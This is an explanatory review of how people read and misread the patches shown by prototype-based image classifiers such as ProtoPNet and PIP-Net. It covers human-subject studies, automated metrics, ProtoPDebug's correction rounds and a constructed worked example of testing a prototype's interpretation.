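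The study also can't isolate the effect of the rectangle. ProtoPNet and GradCAM differ in how they mark a region, but also in the underlying network, the mistakes it makes and the amount of information on the screen. To attribute the result to the rectangle, researchers would have to show people the same matches with and without it.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* names confirmation bias as one reason people find it hard to guess a model's prediction, and concludes that prototype models aren't yet reliable enough to support decisions. In HIVE, people accepted too many wrong predictions. This result supports caution about using these models whatever the cause, but it is much weaker evidence that the cause was confirmation bias.

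### Objections to HIVE's design

Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE a flawed test of prototype networks. They object that it covers only two such networks and one collection of images, which limits how far its results apply to later designs. They also object to what participants saw and how they answered.

They argue that four-point ratings are unreliable because people interpret the options differently. One person may choose "somewhat similar" where another would choose "somewhat not similar". This most weakens the comparison of similarity ratings. The main results depend only on whether people placed a prediction in the upper or lower half of the scale, so how strongly they expressed their confidence matters less.

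Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE judges explanations by whether people identify the correct species, although nothing suggests that participants knew the fine distinctions among 200 species. This is a serious problem if the goal is to understand the network, because a prototype can be clear and still support a wrong answer. It matters less when testing whether patches help ordinary users catch mistakes, since most users aren't experts either.

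Their strongest objection is that HIVE hides the similarity scores and separates the prototypes by species, while the network uses the scores of all its prototypes to decide. A viewer who saw that a match scored 1.4 instead of 6.5 might have doubted it. The acceptance rates therefore apply to a simplified display. ProtoPNet's full display might do better, or it might do worse because a precise number can make a poor match look scientific.

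Finally, Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE's use of ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's default rectangles, which can include far more than the activated area. This is a fair criticism of the display, but a test of how people react to these networks has to show them what the networks normally display. Davoodi and colleagues used outlines in their own experiments and did not compare them with rectangles, so they can't say how much the rectangles affected HIVE's results.

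### Experiments on misreading a patch

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found a few closely related studies, but no experiment that gives viewers different expectations about the same prototype and measures what they then read into it. It also found none that compares rectangles with other ways of marking the same prototype.

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell where a prototype will match in a new image. They showed 120 participants a prototype's strongest patches and a new image with four marked regions, then asked which region the prototype corresponded to. Participants could also answer "none of the above". The study compared PIP-Net with two newer methods: DisParQ, which assigns every place in an image to exactly one concept, and CFM, which takes its concepts from a network trained on images and text.

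| Method | All images | Birds | Cars | Everyday objects and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| DisParQ | 69.0% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

Guessing among the four regions would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the patches clearly helped participants. But participants still chose the wrong region for about 4 in 10 of PIP-Net's prototypes and 3 in 10 of DisParQ's. Pardyl and colleagues drew the prototypes from those that mattered most to predictions on randomly chosen images, so people were misreading prototypes that the models use.

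The test detects a misreading only if it leads participants to the wrong part of the image. If a prototype responds to red crowns and a participant thinks it represents heads, both readings lead to the same region of a new woodpecker, so the answer counts as correct. Some wrong answers may also result from the model, because a prototype that responds to several things is hard to predict even for a careful reader. Pardyl and colleagues displayed all the prototypes in the same way and did not vary what participants expected, so the study can't show whether a frame or confirmation bias caused the errors.

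*Tell me why* (2025) asked which concept people would associate with a prototype. For each prototype, participants saw 50 randomly selected examples in which it had contributed to a prediction, a better sample than the strongest matches alone. The paper links one prototype to a bird's breast with 100 per cent consistency and another to humans with 82 per cent. But people can agree on a name and all be wrong about what the network responds to, particularly if they share the same expectation.

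*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) also tests whether people can spot plainly faulty prototypes, using a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with artificial patches added to them. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly represented the added patches, and users were expected to remove them. The researchers chose only prototypes whose rectangles lay entirely on an added patch and whose three closest training patches also showed one. The obvious reading of these prototypes is correct, so the task can't show how people handle a patch whose obvious reading is wrong.

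The best evidence that the form of a display can change what people see in it comes from a study of facial expressions. In *SketchXplain* (2026), people looked at a heatmap, a photograph or a line drawing, sometimes for only a thirtieth of a second, and tried to recognise the expression that a classifier had predicted. Those who saw heatmaps strongly tended to answer "neutral", whatever the expression. Line drawings produced less of this bias. However, people may have answered "neutral" because they couldn't make out an expression, and none of the displays used prototypes or rectangles.

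Researchers could measure misreading directly by showing two groups the patches of a prototype known to respond to colour. They would tell one group that the prototype represents the shape of a beak and give the other no hint, then ask both which of several new patches would score highly. If the first group more often chose beaks of the right shape but the wrong colour, expectation would be the cause. Repeating the test with a rectangle, an outline and an unmarked photograph would show how much the frame contributes to the misreading.

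## Checking whether a patch has been understood

A viewer understands a prototype patch if they can predict which new photographs will score highly on that prototype. Someone who thinks the prototype represents a red crown should expect a high score for an unfamiliar bird with a red crown and a low score for a similar bird without one. If the model's scores differ from these predictions, the viewer has misread the patch. Someone who merely finds the patch convincing hasn't made a prediction that the scores could contradict.

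Many evaluations ask only whether people find the explanations convincing, and such ratings cannot reveal that a viewer has misread a patch. In the ProtoViT study, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), participants rated how well they understood the model's reasoning. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to heart recordings, asked whether each match was convincing, and *ProDG* (2026) had people rate visual similarity from 1 to 5. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) replaced human judgement with two formulas for visual similarity because a user study was not feasible.

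*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues against simple satisfaction questionnaires and recommends extra questions that check whether people's answers are accurate. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to predict what a program would do in a car-racing game, in both familiar and new situations. Prototypes, which here were moments from the game, helped people foresee the program's failures but did not make them more confident overall, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have shown the benefit.

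Even an informal prediction of what a prototype will match can expose a problem. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a ProtoPNet prototype that shows a rusty blackbird's neck. A viewer would expect it to match other necks, but in the closest test photographs the similarity is highest at the eyes, the beak or the neck. Another prototype shows a snowmobile's skis but matches wheels, tracks and even the whole vehicle. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues partly blame imprecise upsampling, so a prediction may fail because of the picture rather than the prototype.

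### Three tests with human viewers

Davoodi and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test six part-prototype methods and ACE, which groups similar pieces of images to find recurring visual concepts but doesn't classify anything. The images showed birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. Workers had to pass a qualification test with no mistakes, and each batch of questions included some with known answers.

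In the acceptability test, workers compared two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one, both or neither. They were to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying, for example, that the photograph showed a bird because of this part. The similarity test offered the same choices, but each option paired a prototype with the region it matched in a new photograph. These prototypes were the most important for classifying that photograph. In the class-guessing test, workers saw a photograph with the model's ten strongest prototypes and guessed which class the model had predicted.

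| Method | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match similar | Class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |

A patch passes the acceptability test if it shows a recognisable, relevant part of the subject. A clear picture of a bird's head will usually pass, regardless of what the prototype responds to. TesNet's patches were almost always acceptable, yet workers judged fewer than half of its matches to be similar to the prototype.

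The similarity figures could be too low, because the instructions asked workers to pick the pair whose regions were closer to each other. Some may have picked only the better pair when both were similar. However, workers chose "none" more often than "both" in all 21 pairings of methods. This follows because the two methods' percentages add up to less than 100 in every pairing, and they would add up to 100 if "none" and "both" were equally common. Workers evidently saw many matches as dissimilar.

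Some of these mismatches may come from the display. The outlines followed upsampled heatmaps, which did poorly in the deletion tests, so workers may have compared a prototype with the wrong part of the new photograph.

### Guessing the class by counting votes

Workers could guess ProtoPNet's class 96 per cent of the time because the display included class numbers. Each of the ten prototypes came with the number of its class and a relative confidence, which was its score as a percentage of the highest score. The instructions told workers to look at these numbers. Here is a constructed example:

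| Class number | Relative confidence of its prototypes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100, 90, 75, 70, 60 | 395 |
| 42 | 65, 55 | 120 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 61 | 45 | 45 |
| 103 | 40 | 40 |

A worker can choose class 17 without looking at the pictures. ProtoPNet itself adds up its prototypes' scores in much the same way. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the model's prediction stayed the same when they kept just the ten strongest prototypes. The numbers on the screen were therefore enough to determine the model's answer, and in most cases a worker could probably have found it with a simple count.

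The result for ProtoPool fits this explanation. Its prototypes can belong to several classes, so workers saw three class numbers beside each one and had no clear vote to count. They guessed correctly only 48.8 per cent of the time, although they could still see the pictures. ProtoPool's patches also had the lowest similarity rating of the six part-prototype methods, which may explain some of the difference.

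The test shows that people can follow the last step of ProtoPNet's decision, which is what Davoodi and colleagues designed it to measure, but it can't show that anyone understood the patches. Researchers could check whether the pictures helped by repeating the test without them. If workers still guessed correctly 96 per cent of the time, the patches would have added nothing.

A model can classify well even when its prototypes don't look like the patches they match, as with the car prototypes in the bird classifier. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with only one prototype for each of the seven groups of animals. It classified about 88 per cent of the images correctly, although its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. To be classified correctly, a photograph only has to lie closer to the prototype of its own class than to the other six, and it can still be far from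 that prototype.

### What automated checks measure

Computers can check thousands of prototypes without recruiting anyone. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller apply 22 metrics to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The table groups them by purpose, and a few metrics serve more than one:

| Purpose | What the metrics compute | Main result |
|---|---|---|
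| Completeness of the picture | With noise added outside the marked box: movement of the best match, the box and the pattern of high similarities; change in the prototype's score, the similarity map and the saliency map | Mixed for all models, best for PIP-Net |
| Stability | With small changes to colour, brightness, sharpness, noise and compression: the same changes in matches and similarity maps, plus changes in the prototype's rank, the class scores and the predicted class's rank | PIP-Net most stable |
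| Distinctness | Distance between different prototypes' best matches; overlap of their similarity patterns; angles between prototypes and between their nearest latent patches, within and across classes; spread of a prototype's scores over the test images | PIP-Net's prototypes most distinct |
| Focus on the object | Share of the object that the picture covers; share of the picture on background; difference in activation on and off the object; consistency with labelled body parts | Consistency generally low |
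| Size of the explanation | Prototypes in use; prototypes active per image; share of final weights that are zero; ratio of negative to positive weights | PIP-Net smallest per bird photograph |

The size metrics show most clearly how much a display of only a few patches can leave out. A prototype counts as active if its score is at least a tenth of the highest score for that photograph. On average, a bird photograph activated 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes but only 68 of PIP-Net's 858. Most of ProtoPNet's active prototypes have little direct effect on the winning class, because 99.3 per cent of the weights in its final layer are zero. Even so, a viewer who sees ten patches can't tell how much the others contributed.

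The consistency metric is less informative because its formula, as printed, can't distinguish a prototype that nearly always matches one body part from one that matches two parts equally often. The formula takes the share of photographs in which each part lies inside the box around the prototype's match, then averages these shares over the parts. Suppose the box always contains either the head or the wing, but never both. If it contains the head in 95 per cent of photographs and the wing in 5 per cent, the average over these two parts is 50 per cent. The average is also 50 per cent if each part appears in half of the photographs.

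The example pictures are better evidence that the prototypes are mixed. Schlinge and colleagues report that they could often guess a prototype's concept from one image, but then the training image closest to the prototype showed something else. They found such mismatches even in PIP-Net, which has the best scores overall.

A good score also doesn't show that a viewer has read the patch correctly. For example, a prototype that responds only to red crowns would do well on most of these metrics, because its matches would always lie on the head, never touch the background and stay in place when someone adds noise. Its scores would be the same whether a viewer read it as "red crown" or "woodpecker's head". None of the 22 formulas includes what a viewer believes, and the evaluation had no human participants. Bad scores are more useful, because they can rule out a reading. If a prototype's matches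 really move between the head and the wing, "head" must be wrong or incomplete.

### What a misreading costs

Misreadings matter most when people use the patches to repair a model. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduce ProtoPDebug, which lets users mark what a ProtoPNet should forget or keep. It works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the user sees the training images that activate it most, usually five, with the activated areas highlighted.
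2. If an area seems to show something irrelevant, such as a branch, ProtoPDebug cuts out the box that contains 95 per cent of the activation. It turns the cut-out into latent patches and adds them to a list of forbidden concepts.
3. If an area seems especially good, ProtoPDebug adds its cut-out to a list of concepts to keep.
4. The network trains again with two extra penalties. One grows when a prototype responds to a forbidden concept, and the other grows when a prototype fails to respond to a concept that the user wanted to keep.
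5. The rounds end when the user finds nothing more to forbid.

Suppose a species' two prototypes score 3.9 and 1.5 on a forbidden branch. The forgetting penalty is the higher score, 3.9, and training lowers it by moving the first prototype away from the branch. Deleting that prototype would be less reliable, because another prototype could learn the same branch when the network trains again.

In the main experiment, ten laypeople in each round judged whether a highlighted patch covered part of a bird or almost only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96 per cent of the time. ProtoPDebug treated a patch as background if at least 80 per cent of them said so. For the five species that received corrections, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most images of a species and is usually right when it predicts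 that species. Since F1 doesn't depend on how prototypes are displayed, this is good evidence that the corrections helped.

But the participants only had to see whether a patch was on the bird, which they could do without understanding the prototypes. High agreement on that question is no evidence that the score came from the highlighted pixels.

A user may reject a sound prototype. If upsampling highlights a branch while the score comes from the bird beside it, users will all agree that the patch shows background. ProtoPDebug then cuts out the box around the branch and penalizes the prototype for responding to what is in it. If the box contains only the branch, the penalty may have little effect, because the prototype never responded to branches. If it also contains the edge of a wing, training may push the prototype away from a useful feature. A method that switches off rejected prototypes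 would lose the sound one immediately. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* describes this kind of correction for bone fractures and skin cancer.

A user may also accept a faulty prototype. If the patch lies on the bird but the score depends on the water behind it, the laypeople will say "bird" and the fault will remain. Marking even one such patch as one to keep could spread the fault to all of the class's prototypes. The remembering penalty depends on the lowest score between any of these prototypes and any kept concept, so training pushes every prototype to respond to every kept concept.

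The last round of an experiment on chest X-rays used the remembering penalty, unlike the bird experiments. In the X-ray experiment, ProtoPDebug raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. Bontempelli and colleagues corrected only obvious faults, such as prototypes that marked an arm or an area outside the body. They note that an expert would have to judge the patches within the lungs. But even an expert can't see which property of a region produced the score.

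### A check from start to finish

Before keeping or forbidding a prototype, a user can test their interpretation of it. In a constructed example, a ProtoPNet prototype's patch shows the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its closest training patches show more heads of the same species. The user writes down one interpretation, "red crown", and an alternative that also fits the patches, "woodpecker's head".

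Next, the user decides what counts as a high score. The prototype usually scores above 3 on photographs of its own species and below 3 on others, so 3 is a sensible limit. The user then collects eight photographs that were not part of the display and predicts a high or low score for each one under both readings. The set includes near misses, such as a woodpecker without any red. Only after writing down the predictions does the user run the model:

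| Photograph | Prediction for "red crown" | Prediction for "woodpecker's head" | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male red-bellied woodpecker | high | high | 5.6 |
| Same photograph, red feathers recoloured grey | low | high | 1.6 |
| Same photograph, wing tinted green | high | high | 5.4 |
| Pileated woodpecker with a red crest | high | high | 4.9 |
| Female downy woodpecker, no red | low | high | 1.3 |
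| Redpoll, a finch with a red forehead | high | low | 4.2 |
| Red-winged blackbird, black head and red shoulder | low | low | 4.4 |
| Blue jay | low | low | 0.8 |

"Woodpecker's head" is right for only four of the eight photographs, no better than chance. It would have seemed correct if the user had looked only at the red-bellied and pileated woodpeckers. The recoloured photograph is strong evidence that red matters, because the bird's shape and surroundings stayed the same while the score fell from 5.6 to 1.6. The green wing is a control, which shows that editing a photograph doesn't always lower the score.

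"Red crown" is right seven times, but its one failure is important. The blackbird has no red on its head and still scores 4.4, so the prototype doesn't need a crown. "Red feathers anywhere on the bird" would fit all eight scores. However, the user chose this reading after seeing them, so they can't also serve as a test of it. It needs new photographs:

| Photograph | Prediction for "red feathers" | Model's score |
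|---|---|---|
| Rose-breasted grosbeak with a red breast | high | 3.9 |
| Same photograph, breast recoloured blue | low | 0.9 |
| Summer tanager, red all over | high | 3.6 |
| Brown sparrow beside red berries | low | 1.1 |

All four predictions are correct, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 16. The sparrow's score also suggests that red objects near a bird are not enough to produce a high score. The reading could still fail on other photographs. For example, nobody has tested whether orange feathers produce a high score, or whether poor light changes the result.

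This procedure tests an interpretation of the patches, but researchers can use the same photographs to test whether showing the patches helps people predict scores. They would show one group the patches and tell another group only that the prototype belongs to a woodpecker. The patches help only if the first group predicts more accurately. The second group might simply predict high scores for woodpeckers and low scores for other birds, which would be right for four of the first eight photographs.

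Checking all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's prototypes this way, with eight photographs each, would take 16,000 predictions. To understand one decision, a user can start by checking the ten prototypes of the predicted species, which takes 80 predictions, beginning with those that added most to the total.
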